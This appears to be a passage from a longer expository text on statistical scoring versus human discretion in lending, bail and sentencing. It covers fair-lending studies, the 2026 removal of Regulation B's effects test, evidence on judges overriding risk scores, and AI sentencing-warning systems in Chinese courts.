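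The Act gives lenders a small legal reason to prefer statistical scoring to individual judgement. A statistically sound scoring system may award points for age, as long as it does not penalise applicants aged 62 or over, while a lender relying on judgement generally may not count age for or against anyone. The practical advantage was probably larger, because a lender accused of rejecting a woman for her sex could show that its formula left sex out, while a loan officer who had used judgement could only deny the motive.

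### A scorecard with a cut-off

The following scorecard is invented, but it works like real ones. The applicant wants a small personal loan.

| Fact in the credit record | Points available | This applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst late payment in two years | None 75, one month 50, three months or more 20 | One month | 50 |
| Share of her credit limits in use | Under 30% 60, 30 to 70% 40, over 70% 15 | 25% | 60 |
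| Age of oldest account | Over ten years 50, three to ten 35, under three 15 | Five years | 35 |
| Applications for credit in six months | None or one 30, more 15 | One | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **175** |

The designers chose the points so that past borrowers with a total of 180 repaid 15 times for every default, and so that each extra 20 points doubles those odds. At a score of *s*,

odds of repayment = 15 × 2^((s − 180) ÷ 20), and chance of default = 1 ÷ (1 + odds).

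Suppose the lender earns $300 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $4,500 on one that goes bad. It breaks even when 15 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, so it sets the cut-off at 180, the score that matches those odds. The applicant's odds of repaying are about 12.6 to 1, a 7.4% chance of default, so the lender turns her down. If her oldest account had been eleven years old instead of five, she would have scored 190 and got the loan.

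Regulation B requires the lender to give her specific reasons if she asks. Here the reasons would be the late payment, which lost her 25 points, and the short history, which lost her 15. She can check both, whereas an applicant whom a loan officer had refused for a poor "reputation" had much less to check.

### Who gets approved

No item on this scorecard mentions race, but any of them could be a proxy for it. Staff of the Federal Reserve Board tested for this in the 2007 report to Congress. They matched the credit records of 301,536 people to the race, sex and age that Social Security had on file, and built their own score from 19 of the 312 facts in the records. Then they recalculated the points using people of one race only. A fact that helped predict repayment only because it stood in for race should lose its points in this test, but the scores hardly changed.

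The result for age was different. When the staff recalculated the points within one age group, older people's scores rose and those of younger people and recent immigrants fell, because the length of a person's credit history had partly served as a proxy for age. Dropping length of credit history would have made the score less accurate, because it also predicted default among people of the same age.

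The staff also found that black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than others with the same score, while Asians and recent immigrants did so less often. On this evidence, the scores did not exaggerate black borrowers' risk of default. Differences in wealth, jobs and education might explain why similar credit records led to different outcomes, but the staff lacked data on them.

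*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) describes an early direct test of whether scoring treats applicants better than people do. It used about 1,000 affordable-lending loans that Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, had purchased in the early 1990s. Freddie Mac's own underwriters reviewed the files by hand and accepted about 52%. The 2000 version of its software accepted about 87% and still predicted default more accurately than the underwriters did. The gains were especially large for borrowers whom lenders had tended to neglect.

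That difference may be overstated, because Freddie Mac sold the software and the sample included only loans that some lender had already approved, which left out applicants refused at the start. The software's greater accuracy matters more than its higher approval rate, since a company can raise approvals simply by lowering the cut-off. Greater accuracy let the software accept more people without the extra defaults that carelessly lowering the cut-off would have brought.

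The best recent evidence comes from *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), which covers nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. It uses confidential data on applicants' credit scores, debts and deposits, and on the recommendation that government-backed software gave the lender. The software is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, and the lender does not have to follow its recommendation. Lenders refused about 18% of black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table gives the gaps in refusal rates in percentage points.

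| Held constant | Black–white gap | Hispanic–white gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| The above, plus credit score, debt, size of deposit, income, place and lender | 2 | 1 |

If every lender had followed the software's recommendations, the gap in approval rates between black and white applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points. Most of the gap comes from the information used in the decision, such as credit scores, which were about 40 points lower on average for black applicants.

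In the early 1990s Alicia Munnell and colleagues made a similar calculation from lenders' files and found that lenders refused black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than comparable white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the large fall, from 8 points to 1 or 2, to better compliance with the law, and mention automated underwriting as one of the changes that can reduce biased decisions. Their data cannot show how much each contributed.

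The researchers doubt that even the last 2 percentage points are all discrimination. After they allowed for everything in their data, the software still turned down black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than white ones. The software had no information on race, so this gap must have come from facts missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. The unexplained gap was also close to zero at the lenders that were most lenient with white applicants. That pattern would make sense if strict lenders asked for more savings and black applicants less often had them, but prejudice would not obviously produce it.

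This argument is good but incomplete. A lenient lender has fewer borderline cases, so prejudice could change fewer decisions. The software found no hidden extra risk among Hispanic and Asian applicants, yet lenders refused them 1 to 1.4 percentage points more often. At least ten of the hundred largest lenders had unexplained gaps of 4 points or more.

Giacoletti and colleagues (2023) found a much larger role for lenders' behaviour, attributing at least half of a 7-point racial gap to unequal treatment. They used the timing of loans within the month, reasoning that applicants do not become safer borrowers in the last week, so any change in the gap then must come from lenders. But the 7-point gap was not adjusted for credit scores, debts or deposits, and the inference fails if different kinds of applications reach a decision late in the month. Bhutta and colleagues had richer data, so their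 smaller estimate is more convincing for approvals. They kept that estimate, 1 to 2 points, when they published their study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

They also looked for discrimination before and after the decision, and found no clear sign that lenders discouraged minority customers from applying or understated their incomes. But minority borrowers reported worse service, such as late closings. Other researchers have found that minority applicants are more likely to complete an application when the loan officer also belongs to a minority.

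### What borrowers pay

Two approved borrowers can still pay different interest rates. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace (2022) found a way to test whether these differences reflect risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee many American mortgages against default and charge the lender a fee from a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. If two borrowers are in the same box of the grid, the lender pays the same fee for both and bears almost none of the risk of default, so it has no reason related to creditworthiness to charge one of them more.

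Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher mortgage rates. An earlier draft of the study, on loans from 2009 to 2015, estimated the difference at about 0.08 percentage points on home purchase loans and 0.04 on refinancing. On a $200,000 mortgage, 0.08 points is about $9 a month. The published version estimated the total cost at more than $450 million a year.

Online lenders, which use far fewer loan officers, also had racial gaps in what they charged borrowers. In the published results, these gaps were about as large as other lenders' on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on some FHA loans. Software can produce such a gap without any information on race if it charges more to customers who are unlikely to shop around or who live where few lenders compete.

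Researchers disagree about the size of the racial gap in mortgage rates. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to lower their interest rate. If white borrowers do this more often, they will have lower rates without getting a better deal. Bhutta and Hizmo made this argument in 2021 using FHA loans. In the 2018–19 data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences of 0.01 percentage points for black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic ones, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan, plus $40 to $80 in upfront fees. These sums are small for the typical borrower, but differences in risk don't obviously justify them.

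### Loans without a loan officer

Under the Paycheck Protection Program of 2020 and 2021, private lenders made about $800 billion in loans to small businesses. The federal government guaranteed all of the loans, so the program was a rare test of automation in which creditworthiness hardly mattered. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) estimated owners' race from information such as their names and compared where owners of different races got their loans.

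Automated online lenders made about 17% of all the loans but more than half of those to black-owned businesses. The difference was smaller but still present among firms in the same industry and ZIP code with loans of the same size. It was larger in places where surveys and other measures suggested more hostility towards black people. The most persuasive evidence is that small banks lent more to black-owned firms after automating their processing during the programme.

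Factors other than prejudice may explain part of this pattern. Automation made small loans cheaper to process and let banks serve customers far from their branches. This may have especially helped black-owned firms, which tended to need small loans and to lack a banker who knew them. Some online lenders also attracted a lot of fraud, although Howell and colleagues concluded that fraud could not fully account for the pattern.

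Lenders in the programme did not have to predict who would repay, so it shows the effect of removing the loan officer more clearly than the effect of scoring. Automating an ordinary loan decision also brings in the applicant's credit record. That may be why the results look much better here than in mortgages, where race-blind software reproduces most of the gap in approvals.

### Thin files

A score can also be less accurate for one group than another, even if it is right on average for both. People with a "thin file" have few accounts or a short credit history, which gives a formula little data to use. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers.

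A hypothetical example shows why this harms people who would have repaid. Two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would default. Everyone in the first group has a long credit file, while everyone in the second has a thin one.

| Out of 100 applicants | Long files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, would repay | 72 | 43 |
| Higher score, would default | 3 | 7 |
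| Lower score, would repay | 8 | 37 |
| Lower score, would default | 17 | 13 |
| **Default rate at the higher score** | **4%** | **14%** |
| **Default rate at the lower score** | **68%** | **26%** |

The lender will accept a default risk of up to 10%. It approves 75 people with long files and refuses only 8 good borrowers in that group. It approves nobody with a thin file, so it refuses all 80 good borrowers in that group. The lender has estimated every risk correctly, and no factor in the score is biased, but the thin files don't contain enough information to separate the good borrowers from the rest.

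Noise does not always hurt applicants. A lender willing to accept a 30% risk would approve everyone with a thin file, including the 20 who would default, but only 75 of those with long files. Noise hurts applicants when the average applicant falls short of the lender's standard, because each must then show that he or she is better than average. Applicants refused for this reason also lose a chance to build a longer file.

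Blattner and Nelson traced most of the imprecision to the credit records rather than the formulas, so adding race to the formulas would not help much. In their simulation of the mortgage market, equally precise scores for everyone would cut the gaps in approval between groups by about half. That result depends on how lenders would respond, but it suggests a remedy that would not require lenders to change how they treat race.

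Better records seem a more promising remedy than more powerful formulas. Fuster and colleagues (2022) found that machine learning would slightly reduce the gaps in mortgage refusals but widen those in interest rates. The Federal Reserve Board suggested adding rent, other regular bills and immigrants' credit histories from abroad, since recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted. Fannie Mae's software did not count rent payments in 2018 and 2019 but has since begun to.

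### Inherited disadvantage and wider access

Lisa Rice and Deidre Swesnik of the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, made the broadest case against scores in *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color* (2013). They argue that the United States has two credit markets. Banks serve mostly white areas, while payday lenders, finance companies and subprime mortgage brokers have concentrated on black and Hispanic ones. A record from the second market usually looks worse because many of its lenders do not report on-time payments, though a debt collector may report a default. Some scores also treat borrowing from a finance company as a bad sign in itself.

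A higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay. On a $200,000 mortgage over 30 years, the monthly payment is about $1,199 at 6% interest and $1,609 at 9%. If a broker steers one of two equally careful families into the 9% loan and both lose some income, that family is more likely to miss a payment. If it does, its credit file will show the missed payment but not the steering, and the next lender will treat the family as a worse risk.

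This objection concerns why borrowers missed payments, so the Federal Reserve's finding that credit records are not proxies for race does not answer it. Missed payments predict further missed payments among white borrowers too, so they still count in the score when the formula is recalculated within one race. Black borrowers defaulted more often than their scores implied, but this does not answer the objection either, because expensive loans and a lack of savings could produce the same result.

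Defenders of scoring compare it with earlier lending practices. Over the quarter-century to 2007, credit became more available to every major racial group, and the Federal Reserve Board concluded that scoring had probably helped. Scoring lets a lender assess a stranger in minutes and so compete for customers anywhere, including places where the only bank is unwelcoming. The evidence that scoring widened access is mostly indirect, because scoring spread so early that few records survive of lending without it. The Board's staff found no compelling evidence that it had helped any one group more than others. Some of the new credit also harmed borrowers, including many families who lost their homes in the foreclosures after 2007.

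Both positions can be right, because scores can let more people borrow in every group and still leave the groups in the same order. The evidence on approvals fits this description well. Lenders now treat similar applicants from different groups much more alike than in the early 1990s, and most of the remaining gap comes from differences in credit records, which earlier discrimination helped to shape. Bhutta and colleagues infer that stricter enforcement against unequal treatment can do little more to close the gap, but they warn that open discrimination might return if enforcement weakened.

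### The effects test and its removal

Regulation B long included an "effects test" aimed at this kind of inherited disadvantage. The test extended the *Griggs* standard from hiring to lending. The official example was a minimum income for an overdraft, which would disproportionately exclude women and minorities. A lender could keep such a policy by showing that it served a legitimate business purpose, such as predicting repayment, unless a challenger found a less discriminatory policy that worked as well.

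The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, abolished the regulation's disparate-impact test in April 2026. A year earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, but the bureau adopted it unchanged. The new rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

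The CFPB's case in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) rests on the wording of the statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race. "Otherwise unavailable" refers to results, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, has no similar phrase. The bureau also worried that lenders who feared liability would start designing their policies with race in mind.

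Opponents cited a Senate committee's report on the 1976 amendments, in which the committee said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. They added that damages under the Act depend partly on how far a violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB replied that a committee report is not law and that the damages clause could refer to degrees of intent. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, though with little analysis, and two have assumed without deciding that they are possible.

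According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the same rule also means that lenders may no longer run special programmes for profit that use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, writes that the old ban had stopped lenders from avoiding black communities when they advertised or opened branches. Credit scores don't protect against such avoidance, because they are used only on people who apply.

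Other federal agencies have taken similar steps. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). By August, the Federal Trade Commission had stopped bringing disparate-impact cases (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

Lenders can still face claims under the doctrine, however. The 2015 ruling covers mortgages, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns that private plaintiffs may continue to bring such claims under the credit statute. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. Romero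 (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association is asking a federal court to strike down the state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued the CFPB over its new rule.

The loss of the effects test may change credit scoring less than either side expects. A score that predicts default has an obvious business purpose, so it would usually have passed the test unless someone could show that an equally accurate score produced a smaller gap. The test mattered more for practices that risk does not explain, such as charging more to customers who don't shop around, or setting stricter standards than the government's software uses when the government bears most of the loss. Lenders can do both without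 intending to discriminate, so under the bureau's reading the Act no longer covers these practices.

Such practices may also become harder to detect in business lending. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped interest rates and reasons for refusal from the data lenders must report on small-business loans.

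## What happens when people may override the score

An override is a human decision to depart from what a rule or score recommends. With most scores, a person makes the final decision. The mortgage lenders that Bhutta and colleagues studied could refuse an applicant whom the software had approved. *Booker* allowed federal judges to depart from the sentencing guidelines, and an appointing officer could pass over the applicant with the highest exam mark.

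Overrides can correct a score in cases its designers did not foresee. Paul Meehl gave the example of a man who regularly goes to the cinema on a certain night. A formula would predict that he will go tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Overrides can also bring back the preferences that reformers introduced the score to remove. A loan officer who approves a friend's son despite a low score can usually find a reason that sounds like a legitimate exception, so the reasons people give are weak evidence that their overrides were justified. It is more useful to check how the overridden cases turned out.

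### A test for bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, devised such a test for bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the law gives bail judges the single aim of releasing most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime.

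A judge may also override a score simply because she is more or less lenient than its designers, which reveals nothing about her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the score at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − misconduct rate if the score had picked the same number of people to release.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. If she had released the 80 with the lowest scores, 12 would have committed misconduct, a rate of 15%, so her overrides added 5 percentage points. The effect is zero for a judge who is unusually lenient but releases people in the order of their scores, and negative for one who knows something useful that the score leaves out.

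Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But cases were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so their cases come close to showing how that whole group would behave. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all 62 judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group were released.

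The data covered 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode the score in 18% of them, detaining 12% of defendants whose scores favored release and releasing 54% of those whose scores favored detention. The misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than if the score alone had been used to release the same share of defendants. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score, and an estimated 69% did worse than random selection. The true value of the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

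The researchers also estimated that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. By the same figures, incidents would still have risen from about 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

The other 10% of judges beat the score. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded facts, so their advantage probably came from information the score did not use. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The worse judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. These judges also detained more low-risk defendants after police arrested someone else who was out on release for a serious violent crime. A judge's experience, race and political party did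 not predict skill, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, only about a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap than the score did. In this city, the judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to be fairer by this measure. New arrests are a flawed record of crime, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on where police patrol.

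### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. The version it introduced in March 2011 asked 12 questions. A man with no verified income (1 point), another case pending (7), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2) and a missed court date (2) would score 12, a moderate risk. A history of drug abuse would add 2 points and make him a high risk. Judges learned only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

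In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. Money bail can keep a poor defendant in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Just before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges allowed release without money bail in only 32% of these. Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months after the law took effect. By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Judges were "going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk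 defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only 4.

This decline looks more like judges returning to their old preferences than correcting the score, since there is no obvious reason why cases the score didn't foresee would become steadily more common. Judges might have learned from experience that the score was poor, but the change in release rates cannot show that.

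Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined why judges had responded to the recommendation. Judges could already see the risk levels before June 2011, so the recommendation told them little about any defendant. Yet low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 50% more likely to avoid money bail. Some of this increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. In a 2025 revision, Albright accounted for those judges and estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

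Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the legislature's recommendation can share the blame for a release that goes wrong. Everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

The recommendation also raised white defendants' chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for black defendants. If judges had followed it in every case, there would still have been a racial gap of 3.3 points, because black defendants had higher scores on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

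Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

Suppose a rural judge and a city judge each let 30% of defendants avoid money bail. The rural judge then starts following the recommendation, and the share in that court rises to 50%. The city judge ignores it and stays at 30%. If 80% of the state's white defendants but only 25% of its black defendants appear before the rural judge, 46% of white defendants and 35% of black defendants now avoid money bail. This opens an 11-point racial gap even though each judge treats both races alike.

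Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political protection in racially mixed places. The evidence is thin, because the link between a judge's response and the share of black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. The 2025 revision no longer presents the racial comparison as a main finding.

### Sentencing in Virginia and bail in Wisconsin

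Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain nonviolent felonies, and it adopted the score partly to send fewer people to prison. In an early version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment. Judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggested that they had aims other than preventing crime.

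A judge who departs from the score because of a defendant's age is not necessarily making a mistake. According to The Washington Informer, Virginia's score adds 13 points for a defendant under 30 but only 9 for an older one who has been to prison at least five times. This may be a sound forecast, because young people reoffend more. But many judges also think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, so a judge may accept the forecast completely and still give the teenager a shorter sentence. The test that Angelova and colleagues used cannot establish whether that judge is right, because it requires a single measurable aim and sentencing has several.

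The Informer also reported that after Virginia adopted the score, black defendants were 4 percentage points more likely than white defendants to be incarcerated and received sentences 17% longer. Those figures do not show how much of these gaps came from the score, how much came from judges' overrides, and how much already existed.

The study in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a stronger design. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, the county ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the defendant's criminal history only when the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that judges could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. They always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident,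 and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

Seeing the printout changed judges' decisions little overall. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the trial to compare decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the recommendation, and by the recommendation alone. Seeing the recommendation did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made.

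This is nearly the opposite of the result from the mid-Atlantic city, perhaps partly because the two courts worked differently. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn what the score had missed. The scores and the judges also differed. The measured effect of a score depends on how readily a particular judge responds to it, so *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates how other judges might have acted in the Dane County cases. The same research group has since run a second trial of the assessment in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses it to look for improvements to the score.

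### Loans above and below the line

Lenders call it a low-side override when they approve an applicant whose score is below the cut-off, and a high-side override when they refuse one whose score is above it. The woman in the earlier scorecard example, who missed the cut-off by 5 points, might get her loan through a low-side override if she explained that her late payment came while she was in hospital. That would be a good correction, but if the loan officer asks for explanations only from applicants who seem familiar or respectable, the practice becomes discrimination.

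The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) collects views on overriding credit scores from lenders and their critics for a Federal Reserve committee. The committee warned that inconsistent overrides could amount to illegal discrimination, and that frequent ones suggest the score does not match the lender's own policy. One contributor, Dan Immergluck, cited Deposit Guaranty, a lender that had favoured white applicants when it overrode its scores. He also warned that a lender could leave discriminatory overrides to outside mortgage brokers, whom examiners were less likely to check, so that its own files would show few or none.

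Fifth Third Bank said that, as a safeguard, a committee that included staff from outside the mortgage business reviewed every refusal of a minority applicant each week. The bank said it refused black applicants in its home market 25% less often than lenders there did overall. It also had lending targets for neglected neighbourhoods and trained its staff, so the reviews may not fully explain the difference.

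At another bank, departures from the score helped poorer applicants. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, by Collins, Harvey and Nigro, examines 2,266 applications for home improvement loans in 1996. The bank considered both its own score and a credit bureau's standard score, but followed neither strictly. The researchers set every method to refuse about 42% of applicants overall and calculated how much more often each would refuse people with below-median incomes than people with higher incomes.

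| Method of deciding | Gap in refusal rates between income groups |
|---|---|
| Bank's own score, followed strictly | 30.8 points |
| What the bank actually did | 23.5 points |
| Statistical model of a loan officer's judgement | 13.0 points |
| Credit bureau score, followed strictly | 11.4 points |

The bank narrowed the gap by about 7 points by not following its own score strictly, though some of that came from its use of the bureau score rather than from staff judgement. Switching entirely to the bureau score would have done much more to narrow the gap for poorer applicants, and so would changing the bank's own score. In a model based on the score's ten factors, the gap fell from 24.7 points to 14.4 when the researchers left out income, the applicant's highest credit limit and enquiries from finance companies. But the study had no data on repayment, so it cannot show which method best picked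 out people who would repay.

### Whether to take the power away

The case for removing overrides rests on averages. If 90% of judges do worse than the score, defendants as a group would be better off without overrides, even though some overrides are good. A court can't simply reserve the power for its best judges. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the score, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them. Someone who wants to keep overrides has to defend keeping a low-risk defendant in jail because a stranger on release committed a violent crime that week. Nothing about the defendant has changed, and the judge may sincerely believe the decision is careful.

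The argument for keeping overrides is that a score leaves out relevant facts. One report from the mid-Atlantic city concerned a homeless defendant charged with endangering children. The recommendation based on the score was release with regular visits to a pretrial officer. The officer disagreed, noting that the defendant posed a threat to the victim, a witness or the community, showed signs of a mental illness that might prove harmful, and was already on release for similar charges. The score accounted for the earlier release but not the threat or the illness. Without overrides, the judge would have had to release the defendant despite the officer's warning.

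Designers could add the officer's warning to the score, since it predicted misconduct and the less skilled judges gave it too little weight. But the result would then depend on the officer's opinion. Officers in that city recommended overriding the score in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain someone. Requiring judges to follow the new score would give those officers more power, much as binding sentencing judges gave prosecutors more power.

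The argument for removing overrides is therefore strongest when a decision has one measurable aim and the person deciding has little information that the score leaves out. Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city came close to meeting both conditions. The argument is weaker in Dane County, where the judges did better than the recommendation, and weaker still in sentencing, where following a forecast exactly would mean giving up other lawful aims. A court could keep overrides but limit them, as the federal parole board did when it required written reasons and a second examiner's approval. That would probably stop some careless overrides, but not those of an official who can give a respectable reason for acting on an old preference.

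### A human signature and the appearance of fairness

Courts have another reason to keep a person in charge, because people tend to see a machine's decision as less fair than a human judge's. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human review changes this. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

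Giving a human the final say eliminated the difference in perceived fairness, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. The difference disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

Seeming fair has some value, since people may be more willing to accept a court's decision if they think the procedure was fair. But a procedure is actually fair only if similar people get similar results for good reasons, and if its mistakes do not fall more heavily on one group. The participants' ratings cannot establish either condition. A judge who approves every recommendation without reading it changes no outcomes, yet makes the procedure seem fairer. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges' overrides made decisions less accurate on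 average than if the score alone had been used, but giving judges the final say might still have reassured the public.

Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results makes this more worrying. Judges may follow a recommendation partly because its designers will share the blame, and the public may trust it because a judge approved it. A judge can then adopt a bad recommendation that no one has properly checked.

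## AI systems brought in to check or replace officials

Courts, governments and arbitration bodies have begun to use AI in decisions where people have a reputation for being inconsistent, corrupt or slow. China's courts use software that warns judges when a sentence departs from those in similar cases. Albania has appointed an AI "minister" to end corruption in public contracts. In the United States, an AI arbitrator drafts rulings in construction disputes. The institutions behind these systems now say that people will make the final decisions, so the problems with overrides and nominal human review apply here too.

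### Warnings to Chinese judges

Chinese judges already had national sentencing guidelines, which the provinces supplemented with more detailed ones. The Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, saw AI as another way to achieve "same case, same sentence". The government's 2017 AI plan, quoted in The China Story's *Smart Courts*, described a "smart court" as having a data platform that covered trials, personnel and "dynamic monitoring". The platform was therefore meant to monitor judges as well as help them.

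A typical warning system extracts facts from the case file, such as the amount stolen and any earlier convictions. It then finds past judgments with similar facts, works out the usual sentence and compares it with the judge's draft. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the system warns the judge and, in some courts, a senior colleague.

Software that learns the usual sentence from past judgments can preserve an old bias. Suppose that for the same theft, judges used to give local residents 12 months on average and migrant workers from other provinces 16, and that the records contain equal numbers of cases from the two groups. The software warns about any draft sentence that differs by more than 3 months from the average of the matched cases. The table shows the result for a migrant worker.

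| How the software matches cases | Sentences that bring no warning | Judge gives 16 months | Judge gives 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores where the offender is from | 11 to 17 months | No warning | No warning |
| Counts where the offender is from | 13 to 19 months | No warning | Warning |

In the first case, judges can keep giving migrants 4 extra months without any warning. In the second, the software warns judges who treat a migrant like a local. This bias is harder to find than one in a printed sentencing table because the program selects the similar cases anew each time.

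Stern, Liebman and colleagues, in *Automating Fairness?* (2021), gave an early account of how China's courts came to lead the world in using automated analysis to monitor judges and standardise their decisions. They found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. They also warned that enthusiasm for government by algorithm could accompany attacks on judges' authority.

People disagree about whether closer control of judges is a side effect of the policy or part of its purpose. Papagianneas, in *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, reviewed how Chinese scholars discuss the policy and found four guiding ideas: efficiency, consistency, transparency and supervision, and fairness. Since supervision is on that list, control looks like one of the aims. Such control can still be legitimate, because a warning about a wildly harsh sentence may allow a senior judge to prevent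 an injustice. But a warning could also pressure a judge who had a good reason to be lenient.

The Supreme People's Court set out its plan for judicial AI in a December 2022 opinion, which called for a largely complete system of AI applications in the courts by 2025 and a model for others to follow by 2030. The opinion says that AI may not replace judges, however far the technology advances, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. Judges may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time. Its results may serve only as a reference for judges and those who supervise them.

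This last provision makes judges less free to ignore a warning. Like the Kentucky judges in Albright's study, a Chinese judge whose superiors can see the warning may find it safer to move towards the usual sentence, even in an unusual case.

*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026), a newer study, compares Chinese courts with those in the United States, Britain and Australia. It argues that the courts share terms such as "bias", "fairness" and "transparency" but interpret and apply them very differently, and so may want different things from AI. In China's warning systems, for example, fairness mainly means consistency between judges.

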